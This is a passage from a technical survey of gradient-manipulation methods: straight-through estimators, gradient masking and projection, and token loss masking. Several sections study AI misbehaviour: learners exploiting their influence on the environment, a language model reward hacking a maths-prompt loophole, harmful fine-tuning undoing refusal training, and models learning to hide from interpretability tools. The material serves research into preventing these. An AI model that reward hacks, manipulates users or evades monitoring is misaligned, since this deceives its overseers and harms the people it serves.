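With plain gradient training, the learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, keeping the loss and reward the same. This method runs many learners in parallel, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often exploited their influence on the environment.

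The incentive came back partly because selection compares results over a longer period than the inner training does. But it also came back when selection took place after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago too, so it is probably receiving the benefit when agents are compared. This correlation can also mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although its training gave future rewards no weight.

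As a countermeasure, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that any investment benefited a different learner. This context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its original level in both tests, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population and selection at every step.

It did not work in their simulation of news recommendation, where users grow more interested in the topics they see and return more often if they like what they get. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests further and faster. Above 60% accuracy, it changed them more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

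Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the outer loop of the same simulation, where the incentive had entered. They scored each recommender as if users' preferences had followed a default course, and selected among them by that score. Over 100 runs, preferences drifted less and accuracy barely fell. Some drift remained. Even random recommendations caused some, because users in the simulation always become more interested in what they see. Accurate recommendations show people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift even when the recommender has no incentive to cause it.

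### Keeping consequences out of the whole training process

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from a single gradient to every step that shapes the model. It describes a predictor trained to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed dataset. No part of training may favour a version of the predictor because of the effects its answers would have. This rules out both rewarding good outcomes and choosing between saved versions by how well each performed after deployment.

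The predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. One suggested training objective separates its beliefs about the past from its predictions about the future:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Q_past covers the dataset D and its causes, and Q_future covers what happens next. Predictions about the future build on beliefs about the past, but the stop-gradient prevents the loss on those predictions from changing the beliefs. The loss on future predictions therefore cannot push the predictor toward an account of the past just because that account makes the future easier to predict.

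If several self-fulfilling answers exist, code outside the network chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the predicted risk of harm. This addresses the bank-run problem if the risk estimates are good. Later training runs may still include events observed after deployment, so a series of such runs would be a slow form of the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues studied.

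Bengio and colleagues also formally define indifference to consequences as a symmetry in which swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand must make no difference. In one example, forecasts influence whether a number moves up or down at each step. A predictor that meets the definition cannot steer the number from both sides towards a target above zero, because it would have to pull equally hard towards the mirror-image target below zero. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues have not yet established whether their stop-gradient objective satisfies this definition.

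## Straight-through estimators for discrete components

Networks with discrete components lack derivatives that they need for training. Rounding a weight to one of a few allowed values, drawing an option at random, and picking the highest score from a list all turn continuous numbers into discrete outcomes. Straight-through estimators can supply a substitute derivative for each of these steps, whereas a stop-gradient removes a derivative that training would otherwise follow.

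### Why discrete steps block learning

A hard threshold, which outputs 1 if its input is above zero and 0 otherwise, is flat almost everywhere, like rounding. Picking the largest of several scores is also flat almost everywhere, because the choice doesn't change until one score overtakes another.

Backpropagation can miss how a parameter affects a random choice. To output 1 with probability p, a program can draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, then output 1 if u < p and 0 otherwise. For almost any fixed u, a tiny change in p leaves the output unchanged, so backpropagation returns a gradient of zero. But the average output is p, so it does change with p. It changes only because of the rare draws that fall between the old and new values of p, which the derivative at a fixed u doesn't account for.

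Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, compared several ways around this. The simplest, which Geoffrey Hinton had proposed in a 2012 lecture, is to treat the threshold in the backward pass as if it copied its input. A stop-gradient is enough to implement this:

y = s + sg(h − s)

Here h is the discrete output and s is a smooth substitute for it. The forward pass uses h, and the backward pass uses the derivative of s.

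One test of the estimator used a network that learns which of its parts to use. For each image of a handwritten digit, a gate switched each of the 2,000 hidden units on or off, and a penalty in the loss kept each gate open about 10% of the time. The test error was 1.39% with the straight-through estimator and 1.89% with an unbiased estimator. A similar network with non-random gates had an error of 1.60%.

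### Choosing among several options

Suppose a network draws one of n options, with probabilities π that a softmax computes from n scores θ. Write the choice D as a list of zeros with a single 1, and let Iᵢ be the list with the 1 in position i. If f is the loss that follows from the choice, the exact gradient of the average loss is

∇ = Σᵢ f(Iᵢ) dπᵢ/dθ

Computing it means running the rest of the network once for every option. With L such choices of K options each, there are Kᴸ combinations to run. The straight-through estimator needs only the one that the network drew:

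∇_ST = ∂f(D)/∂D · dπ/dθ

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, worked out what this approximates. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the exact gradient can also take the form

∇ = Σᵢ Σⱼ πⱼ (f(Iᵢ) − f(Iⱼ)) dπᵢ/dθ

which depends only on differences in loss between options. They proved that the straight-through estimator, on average, replaces each difference f(Iᵢ) − f(Iⱼ) with the slope of f at Iⱼ times the step Iᵢ − Iⱼ. In other words, it guesses the loss of the other options by extending a straight line from the one it drew. This first-order approximation is exact if f is linear. If f is curved, the error can be large, because the options are a full unit apart.

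### An example of the bias

Suppose a unit outputs b = 1 with probability p and b = 0 otherwise, and the loss is (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.3025 when b = 1 and 0.2025 when b = 0, so the expected loss is 0.2025 + 0.10p. Its true derivative with respect to p is 0.10 for every p, so the best choice is p = 0.

The slope of the loss with respect to b is 1.10 at b = 1 and −0.90 at b = 0. On average, the straight-through derivative is therefore

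1.10p − 0.90(1 − p) = 2p − 0.9

Training settles where the substitute gradient is zero, at p = 0.45, with an expected loss of 0.2475 instead of 0.2025. Below 0.45, the substitute has the wrong sign and pushes p up. Bengio and colleagues remarked that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer, but this one-unit example is a counterexample.

The result makes sense because 2p − 0.9 is the derivative of (p − 0.45)², which would be the loss if the unit could output the fraction p itself. The unit can only output 0 or 1, but the backward pass trains it as if it could output 0.45. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe the same process in two steps in *Straight-Through Estimator as Projected Wasserstein Gradient Flow*. First, each sampled output moves slightly down the slope of the loss, as if fractional outputs were allowed. Then the probabilities shift to match the new average. They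 proved that their version of this procedure converges for small enough steps, but here the straight-through update converges to 0.45.

The bias also depends on how the programmer writes the loss. Since b is always 0 or 1, b² equals b, and the same loss can be written as 0.2025 + 0.10b. This formula is linear, so the straight-through derivative is now exactly 0.10 and p goes to 0. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in general, the true gradient depends only on the loss at the discrete options, whereas these estimators also depend on how the loss behaves between them.

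### Trading bias against noise

REINFORCE avoids the bias because it never differentiates the loss with respect to the choice. It multiplies the observed loss by the derivative of the log-probability of the choice:

∇_RF = f(D) · d log π(D)/dθ

The average of the score-function estimator equals the true gradient. But the estimator uses only the loss from each run, which also depends on the network's other random choices, so its estimates are often very noisy. Subtracting a constant baseline from the loss can reduce the noise without changing the average.

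Gumbel-softmax starts from an exact sampling method, which adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the scores and picks the largest total. It then replaces the pick with a softmax at temperature τ, giving a smooth version that has a derivative. Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, distinguish two ways to use it. The plain version sends the resulting fractions through the rest of the network, so it computes an unbiased gradient for a different loss. The straight-through version sends the discrete choice forward and uses the fractions only in the backward pass. Lower temperatures reduce the bias but increase the noise. Their estimator, Gumbel-Rao, averages over many random draws that would have led to the same choice, which reduces the noise without changing the bias or requiring extra runs of the network.

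Liu and colleagues' ReinMax method improves the straight-line guess by averaging the slopes at both options. In the example, this gives ½(1.10 − 0.90) = 0.10, the true derivative. Gourevitch and colleagues note that ReinMax is exact whenever the loss is quadratic.

The example also shows the price. At p = 0.2, the estimators give these derivatives with respect to p:

| Estimator | If b = 1 | If b = 0 | Average | Standard deviation |
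|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 1.10 | −0.90 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1.51 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| ReinMax | 2.75 | −0.56 | 0.10 | 1.33 |

ReinMax is the noisiest because it has to weight the rare outcome heavily. REINFORCE does best here, and a baseline of 0.2825 would remove its noise completely. But a single unit is the easiest case for REINFORCE. Liu and colleagues found that REINFORCE-style methods performed better than ReinMax on simple problems with few variables and large batches, but worse on harder ones.

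In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured gradient noise in a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into discrete variables and reconstructs them. The standard deviation of the gradient was 7.400 for ReinMax and 2.733 for the straight-through estimator. They traced the extra noise to a term in ReinMax that changes with every sample because it uses probabilities halfway between the original ones and the sampled choice. ReinMax-Rao replaces this term with a Gumbel-Rao average. ReinMax-CV keeps the term, but subtracts a similar noisy quantity and adds back an estimate of that quantity's average.

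These are their test losses for two sizes of the discrete code, where lower is better:

| Estimator | 4 variables, 8 options each | 8 variables, 64 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 137.01 | 115.45 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 128.72 | 106.03 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 127.62 | 113.71 |
| ReinMax | 127.27 | 103.35 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 126.60 | 102.76 |
| ReinMax-CV | 126.63 | 102.96 |

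One of the two new methods had the lowest test loss at five of the six sizes tested, but beat ReinMax by only 0.3 to 0.7. Both methods are also about three times slower than ReinMax. Wang and Bui doubt that the bias can fall much further with a reasonable amount of computation, because a better approximation would need second derivatives or the loss at points between the options.

A more accurate gradient does not always lead to better training, and the best choice of estimator seems to depend on the task. Gourevitch and colleagues used several estimators to steer a pretrained image generator towards a text prompt. The plain straight-through estimator did about as well as their new method, REDGE, and much better than ReinMax. In a Sudoku test with a pretrained model that initially solved only 1% of puzzles, the straight-through estimator did much worse than the others, while REDGE raised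 the solve rate to 89%. When they dropped the pretrained model and optimized the digits directly, the best estimators solved more than 90% of the puzzles, but REDGE solved fewer.

### When the substitute points downhill

For deterministic thresholds, the programmer has to choose the substitute slope. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, studied this choice in a two-layer network whose hidden units output 0 or 1. The loss on any single example is flat almost everywhere, but the average loss over infinitely many random inputs is smooth, so they could compare its true gradient with the substitute.

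They considered three stand-ins for the threshold. The identity has slope 1 everywhere, the ReLU has slope 1 only for positive inputs, and the clipped ReLU has slope 1 only between 0 and 1. For the ReLU, the inner product of the average substitute gradient with the true gradient for the first layer is

sin φ · (v·v*)² / (2(2π)^(3/2) ‖w‖)

where w and v are the weights of the first and second layers, v* is the correct second layer, and φ is the angle between w and the correct first layer. This is never negative, so the substitute never points uphill on average. With small enough steps and w bounded away from zero, training with the ReLU or the clipped ReLU lowers the average loss at every step and converges to a local minimum or a saddle point.

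The identity also has a non-negative inner product with the true gradient, exactly twice the ReLU's. It fails because its average gradient is not zero at some local minima of the loss, so training cannot converge there. A substitute derivative must therefore produce a gradient that points in roughly the right direction and averages to zero at local minima.

The minima in the theorem are poor ones that training should leave, but experiments showed the same instability at good minima. Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, with 4-bit activations, which can take only 16 values. Accuracy was 54.16% with the identity, 86.59% with the ReLU and 91.24% with the clipped ReLU. When they started from either of the better solutions and switched to the identity, the loss rose even at a tiny learning rate. The clipped ReLU probably works best because it is flat at both ends,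 like the rounding function it replaces.

*Beyond Discreteness* (2025) studies a two-layer network with 1-bit weights and random Gaussian inputs. It proves that the average of the weights over training converges to the correct solution if the number of examples grows with the square of the problem's dimension. The guarantee for the final weights requires the number of examples to grow with the fourth power of the dimension. In experiments, the guarantees did not hold for inputs from more general distributions.

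In at least one setting, the straight-through update does descend a true loss. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) analyses a two-layer network with 0-or-1 units that starts from zero weights. In the regime studied, the update is exactly a subgradient step (the equivalent of a gradient step for functions with corners) on a hidden convex loss. This makes it possible to bound the error on new data, a guarantee that most straight-through training lacks.

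### The constraint is in the forward pass

The discrete step in the forward pass, not the estimator, restricts what a network can compute, and it would do so equally if REINFORCE supplied the gradient. For instance, all three versions of ResNet-20 had the same 4-bit limit, although their accuracies differed by 37 points. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) relies on this separation between the forward pass and the gradient to fit simulations of random reactions. Each simulated path jumps between discrete states exactly as in the original algorithm, and only the backward pass is smooth. Plain Gumbel-softmax, by contrast, loosens the constraint during training because it outputs a list of fractions, which can carry more information than a single choice.

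A discrete codebook is a learned list of vectors. The network replaces an internal vector with the nearest entry in the list, and the backward pass copies the derivative across as if no replacement had happened. The image generator that Gourevitch and colleagues steered represents each image of 384 × 384 pixels with 576 codes, each of which is one of 16,384 entries. Since 16,384 is 2¹⁴, the codes for an image carry at most 576 × 14 = 8,064 bits, or about one kilobyte, whichever estimator is used.

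Codes are also easier to inspect than arbitrary vectors, because a person can collect all the inputs that produce a given code. But neither the codebook nor the estimator forces a code to have a single recognizable meaning. A code's meaning may depend on the other codes it appears with, and the network may split one concept among many codes.

An entry that is never the nearest receives no training signal from the outputs, so it may stay unused. If only 1,024 of the 16,384 entries were in use, the limit would fall to 5,760 bits per image. Bengio and colleagues described a similar problem in "dead" units, which are off for nearly every input and so rarely get a gradient that could revive them. Their remedy was to track how often each unit is active and raise its bias if that falls too low. This changes the unit directly, without relying on a better derivative.

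A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, so that people can examine them individually. Some versions learn a threshold t for each feature, which passes on its value z if z > t and outputs 0 otherwise. A small change in t matters only when some value lies almost exactly at the threshold, so the ordinary derivative for t is zero. A straight-through estimator can treat the jump as a steep ramp when computing the gradient, so that values near t move t up or down. A narrower ramp approximates the jump more closely but gives noisier updates, because fewer examples fall within it. The threshold guarantees exact zeros, but how many features stay active depends on the penalty in the loss, and a sparse feature can still be hard to interpret.

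Learned binary masks apply the same idea to the parts of a network. Each weight w gets a score s, and the forward pass uses w if s is positive and 0 otherwise. Training keeps w fixed and adjusts s using a substitute for the threshold's derivative. This produces a subnetwork that performs the chosen task, so it seems a natural way to find where a capability is located.

However, a mask can create a capability that the full network never had. Suppose a network uses two weights, 1 and −1, to compute x − x, so its output is always 0. A mask that removes the second weight leaves a subnetwork that outputs x. The remaining weight is sufficient for the task, but the full network did not use it that way. To test whether a network uses the selected weights for a capability, researchers would need to delete them from the full network and check whether the capability disappears.

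The gates in the 2013 experiment are masks that vary with the input. Each gate was fully on or off in the forward pass, but training enforced the target of 10% open gates only loosely, through a penalty. Rounding the gate probabilities at 0.5 after training left the wrong share of gates open, so the team had to tune the cut-off separately.

### Weights that switch back and forth

Training rounded weights with the straight-through derivative can make them oscillate around a rounding threshold. The optimizer keeps a full-precision weight w, while the forward pass uses round(w). If the loss is ½(round(w) − 0.3)², the best rounded value is 0, with a loss of 0.045, compared with 0.245 at 1. When w is just below 0.5, the straight-through derivative is −0.3, so gradient descent increases w. Once w crosses 0.5, the derivative becomes 0.7, and gradient descent decreases w again.

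The weight therefore never settles. It rounds to 1 about 30% of the time, so the average rounded value is 0.3, just as the random unit settled at an average of 0.45. If training stops at an arbitrary step, the weight has a 30% chance of ending with the worse value. A smaller learning rate shortens the steps but leaves these proportions unchanged.

*Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) reports that such oscillation occurs with every quantizer unless training specifically addresses it. Some of the substitute derivatives the paper tested make it less severe, but none prevent it. *Beyond Discreteness* found a related pattern in its 1-bit network. When the training labels contain noise, the weights repeatedly reach the exact solution and then leave it.

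One remedy is to move an oscillating weight away from the boundary. *TetraJet-v2* (2025), a method for training language models with 4-bit numbers, resets such weights to the centre of their current rounding interval once the learning rate is low. In the example, a weight at 0.48 would be reset to 0 and, with a learning rate of 0.01, would take 167 steps to reach the boundary again. But a weight at 0.51 would be reset to 1 and stay near the worse value for a while. *Oscillation-Reduced MXFP4 Training for Vision Transformers* (2025) instead updates these weights less often, using more data and a larger step each time, so that they land further from the boundary.

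Oscillation may also be useful. *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan, 2025) adds a penalty that makes weights oscillate. On two image classifiers, this matched the accuracy of ordinary training with rounding at 3 bits or more. The networks also stayed close to full-precision accuracy when rounded to more bits than they had trained for, which ordinary training with rounding handles poorly. Constant switching may favour solutions that work on either side of a rounding boundary. That helps if the final precision is unknown, but a model with a fixed 4-bit format mainly needs each weight to end on the right side.

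## Discarding gradient components that conflict or drift

Some methods discard part of the gradient because that part seems to teach the network something it should not learn, such as a shortcut that works in only some of the training data or a way of cheating on a reward. Many sets of weights can fit the same data. Discarding part of the gradient changes which set training finds, and therefore how the network behaves on new data.

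### Keeping only what the environments agree on

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with red arrows showing the winning moves and the other with handwritten solutions. A reader could solve every puzzle by following the arrows in one book and the handwriting in the other, but this would not help with a third book. Averaging gradients lets a network learn this kind of combination of shortcuts, because a gradient component that helps with only one book can remain in the average.

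Their remedy, the AND-mask, compares the gradients from d environments, meaning parts of the data collected under different conditions. It keeps component j of the average gradient only if

|Σₑ sign(gₑⱼ)| ≥ τd

where gₑⱼ is that component in environment e. At τ = 1 all the signs must agree, and at τ = 0 the mask has no effect.

Suppose two environments give the gradients (0.9, −0.4) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.85, 0.1), so ordinary training would lower the second weight slightly. That change helps the second environment and hurts the first. The AND-mask with τ = 1 leaves (0.85, 0). A small enough plain gradient step then cannot raise the loss in either environment, because the remaining component has the same sign in both. Signs can also agree by chance, though this is less likely with more environments. If each sign were a coin flip, two environments would agree half the time, but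 16 would agree only once in 32,768.

Parascandolo and colleagues first tested the mask on artificial data with two classes. Some input features form interleaved spirals, which separate the classes the same way in every environment. The others form simple clusters, which separate the classes easily but differently in each environment and become random in the test data. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, ahead of common regularizers and two methods designed for data from several environments.

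They then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, treating each image as its own environment. Ordinary training memorized the data when the labels were random, and the AND-mask prevented this memorization. Both methods learned and generalized when the labels were correct. When a quarter of the labels were random, ordinary training's test accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the mask's accuracy rose slowly and steadily. A variant that compares signs over successive steps also helped networks imitate a skilled player on new levels of CoinRun, a platform game. Parascandolo and colleagues still thought the mask "unlikely to be a practical algorithm for all applications".

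### The AND-mask on standard benchmarks

Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *SAND-mask*, tested the AND-mask on DomainBed, a benchmark that trains image classifiers on several environments and tests them on another. They also tested a successor, the SAND-mask, which weights each component by how well the environments agree on its size as well as its sign. These are the accuracies in percent, with training settings chosen using data from either the training or the test environments:

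| Method | DomainBed average, training data | DomainBed average, test data | Spirals, training data | Spirals, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6 | 68.7 | 45.8 | 94.2 |
| AND-mask | 65.5 | 67.5 | 88.0 | 97.3 |
| SAND-mask | 64.6 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 91.1 |

Both masks scored below ordinary training on DomainBed. On the spirals, the AND-mask's large lead nearly disappeared when the team used the test data to choose settings. Ordinary training can therefore learn the spirals, but the settings it needs cannot be identified from the training environments alone.

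Shahtalebi and colleagues identified several reasons for the AND-mask's weakness. With three environments and random signs, it deletes three quarters of all components, so training can get stuck in "dead zones" where few weights receive a gradient. On the spirals, the mask failed without momentum. Momentum can undermine a mask by moving weights whose gradient is zero, but here it carried training out of the dead zones. A tiny gradient with a noisy sign in one environment can also make the mask delete a component that has a large gradient in another. Finally, the mask leaves the loss unchanged, so any remaining error keeps pulling the network towards a lower training loss, even if that makes it generalize worse.

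Later methods mostly encourage gradients to match across environments instead of deleting the components that differ. The improvements have been small. In *Moment Alignment* (2025), two such methods, Fishr and CMA, were within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training on each of three DomainBed datasets. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), Do, Nguyen and colleagues look for an update that agrees with all environments but stays close to the ordinary one, and describe their results as "competitive".

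### Projecting away conflicts between tasks

Gradients can also conflict when one network learns several tasks. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, which compares whole gradients instead of individual components. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, and PCGrad then removes the part of each that opposes the other:

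g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

PCGrad changes g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁, and adds the results. If the inner product is zero or positive, it changes neither gradient. The two gradients in the AND-mask example have an inner product of 0.48, so PCGrad would not change them, even though their components for the second weight have opposite signs.

The gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1) have an inner product of −2, so PCGrad changes them to (1, 1) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 2). The ordinary sum is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the second gradient, so a small step along it would help only the first task. A small step along the PCGrad sum helps both. But if two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and the update vanishes, even when one gradient is much larger and the total loss could still fall.

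Yu and colleagues point out that conflict alone does no harm, because the ordinary sum is still the correct gradient of the total loss. They expect trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature. An ordinary step then helps the dominant task less than the gradients predict and hurts the other task more than they predict. On a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. A single network trained without it learned fewer than half in each set. Separate networks eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger one.

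It is less clear that PCGrad finds solutions that ordinary training cannot. Rearranging the formula for two conflicting tasks gives

g₁′ + g₂′ = (1 − g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖²) g₁ + (1 − g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²) g₂

This is a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights of 1.5 and 2 in the example. PCGrad therefore changes the relative importance of the tasks at each step. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that a sum of losses with well-chosen fixed weights matched such methods in both training and generalization on a range of language and vision tasks, but searching for those weights took a lot of compute.

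*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) shows that, with two tasks, PCGrad can stop before the total loss reaches a minimum, and suggests that its benefits may come from the regularizing effect of stopping there. With more tasks, the order of the projections matters. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad needs a random order to work well, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

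### Protecting safety training during fine-tuning

Companies that fine-tune language models on customers' data face a similar conflict, because a few harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. At each step, *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from a small set of trusted safety examples. If the two conflict, it applies the PCGrad formula only to the customer's gradient, removing the part that opposes the safety gradient, and then adds the two gradients.

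In one test of SafeGrad, Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, with a quarter of the training data harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, a safety classifier flagged 53.8% of the model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe. Mixing safety examples into the data reduced this to 37.5%, and SafeGrad reduced it to 4.2%. Accuracy on the sentiment task was about 94% in all three cases. Averaged over three models and several proportions of harmful data, SafeGrad cut unsafe answers from 49.3% to 4.2%.

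The projection only partly explains SafeGrad's results, because SafeGrad also uses a different safety loss, which penalizes the model for departing from its original output probabilities on the safety examples. When 20% of the data was harmful, 4.4% of answers were unsafe with this loss and 11.7% with an ordinary one. Yi and colleagues did not test the new loss without the projection, so the projection's own contribution is uncertain. The projection also removes only a small part of the customer's gradient. Even when all the customer's data was harmful, the cosine between the two gradients was only −0.16, so the removed part was 16% as long as the customer's gradient. The full method used 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning.

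A penalty on changes in output probabilities may by itself prevent much of the unwanted behaviour that fine-tuning causes beyond the intended task. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven methods for preventing such behaviour, including gradient projection. The simple penalty outperformed the more sophisticated methods, although better alignment consistently came with some loss of capability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses projection for the opposite problem, to limit the loss of general ability during safety training.

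### Keeping updates within trusted directions

If a reward has a loophole, reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the weights. They compared the main direction in which each weight matrix had moved from its starting values after 20 steps and after 80. In a clean run, the similarity between the two directions was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run with reward hacking, it was about 0.2 lower on average, and below 0.1 in some layers.

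Their method keeps the updates within directions found during clean training:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on clean examples, and record the change in each weight matrix.
2. Split the change into simple parts by singular value decomposition. Each part responds to one pattern in the layer's input and pushes the output in one direction, with a strength σ.
3. Keep the K strongest output directions, as the columns of a matrix U.
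4. During reinforcement learning, replace each gradient matrix G with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

Here Λ is a diagonal matrix that weights each direction by its share of the total strength. For example, if K = 2 and the strengths are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A gradient with a component of 4 along each trusted direction and 4 along a third would keep components of 3, 1 and 0. If an optimizer such as AdamW then rescales individual entries, the step can still have a component outside the trusted directions.

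Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 24,379 maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They tracked hacking through two rewards instead of counting hacked answers. Training used a proxy reward, which the model could earn through the loophole, while the true reward came from tests without the loophole. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. With K = 1, the proxy reward did not reach that level in 400 steps, and with K = 5 or 10, the model showed no hacking for about 200 steps.

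These are the true rewards:

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.000 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

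Sharpness-aware minimization favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes gradient regularization for the same purpose. This method changes the loss by penalizing large gradients.

The trusted directions clearly preserved performance for longer, but the table may make the higher values of K look better than they are. If the stated batch size counts sampled answers, two passes take about 190 steps, just before hacking began for K = 5 and 10. Restricting the updates may also delay hacking simply by slowing all learning. Training with the same number of random directions would test this, but the paper does not include this comparison. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one model and one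 type of loophole.

### Choosing components by their meaning

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, wants to let developers choose what a model learns from each example. Its 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text that does basic maths in pirate language. Training on many such texts improves the model's maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can show which features a training update would strengthen, and a developer could then keep the maths and reject the pirate speech.

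Goodfire reports that projecting the directions for pirate speech out of the gradient fails, because the model learns to express the same thing another way. For example, suppose the amount of pirate speech is a + b, where a and b are weights that start at zero, and the loss is ½(a + b − 1)². Ordinary training raises both weights to 0.5. If a projection deletes the gradient for a, b rises to 1 instead, so the model learns the same amount of pirate speech at half the speed.

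The essay says that other algorithms avoid this problem but does not explain how they work. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, two of the company's leaders acknowledged that the techniques are immature and probably should not yet be used on the most advanced models. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum post, points out that training against an interpretability tool can teach a model to hide from the tool, and that it is unclear whether selecting gradient components avoids this.

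### Useful learning outside, shortcuts inside

All of these methods use limited evidence, such as a few environments or a short clean run, to decide which gradient directions to permit, so they block useful learning that needs other directions. With τ = 1, for example, the AND-mask blocks the gradient to any weight that matters in only one environment, even if the skill it supports is genuine. Deng and colleagues observe that a small K suppresses hacking more strongly but limits what the model can learn.

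Unwanted learning can also come from the gradient components that are kept. One DomainBed dataset, ColoredMNIST, contains handwritten digits in two classes, and each digit's colour is correlated with its class. In one test, colour indicates the correct class in both training environments but usually the wrong one in the test environment. The gradients for using colour agree during training, so a mask based on agreement would keep them. In *Moment Alignment*, ordinary training scored 10.1% on this test, Fishr 10.6% and CMA 10.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

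Trusted directions have a similar gap, because they restrict a layer's outputs but not the input patterns that trigger them. Solving a problem and exploiting a loophole can produce the same written answer, so both may use the same output directions. A layer could therefore learn to respond to the loophole as long as its response points in a trusted direction. Ward and colleagues' routing method uses a monitor's flags to determine which parameters each example updates, so it does not need to separate good directions from bad ones.

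## Withholding the training signal from chosen tokens

A language model learns from text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so developers can leave a token in the text but withhold its training signal. The model still receives the token as input, but training does not directly teach the model to produce it. This gives developers finer control than keeping or removing whole examples, and it does not require them to sort gradient directions into good and bad.

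### A token that the model reads but does not learn to predict

A language model gives a probability p to each possible next token, based on all the tokens before it. Training normally lowers the sum of −log p over every token in the text. Masking some of the tokens changes the loss to

L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where mᵢ is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other.

Masking the loss on "warfarin" in the sentence "After the doctor prescribed warfarin, Ana stopped eating spinach" stops training from raising the probability of "warfarin" after "prescribed". But the network still computes an internal vector for "warfarin" and can use it to predict "spinach". The gradient from "spinach" flows back through that vector, so the network can still learn that warfarin has something to do with diet.

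In supervised training, the text is fixed, so masking a token's contribution to the gradient gives the same update as deleting its term from the loss. The masked gradient is the exact gradient of L, so it passes the symmetry test and the usual theory of descent applies.

Masking a token removes the direct training signal to produce it, but its probability can still change. The same weights produce all the predictions, so training on unmasked tokens can affect it. Wherever training raises the probability of the correct token, it also lowers the total probability of the others.

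### The goldfish loss

Language models sometimes repeat long passages of their training data word for word, which creates copyright and privacy risks. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* by leaving about one token in every k out of the training loss. When the model later starts to reproduce a passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original.

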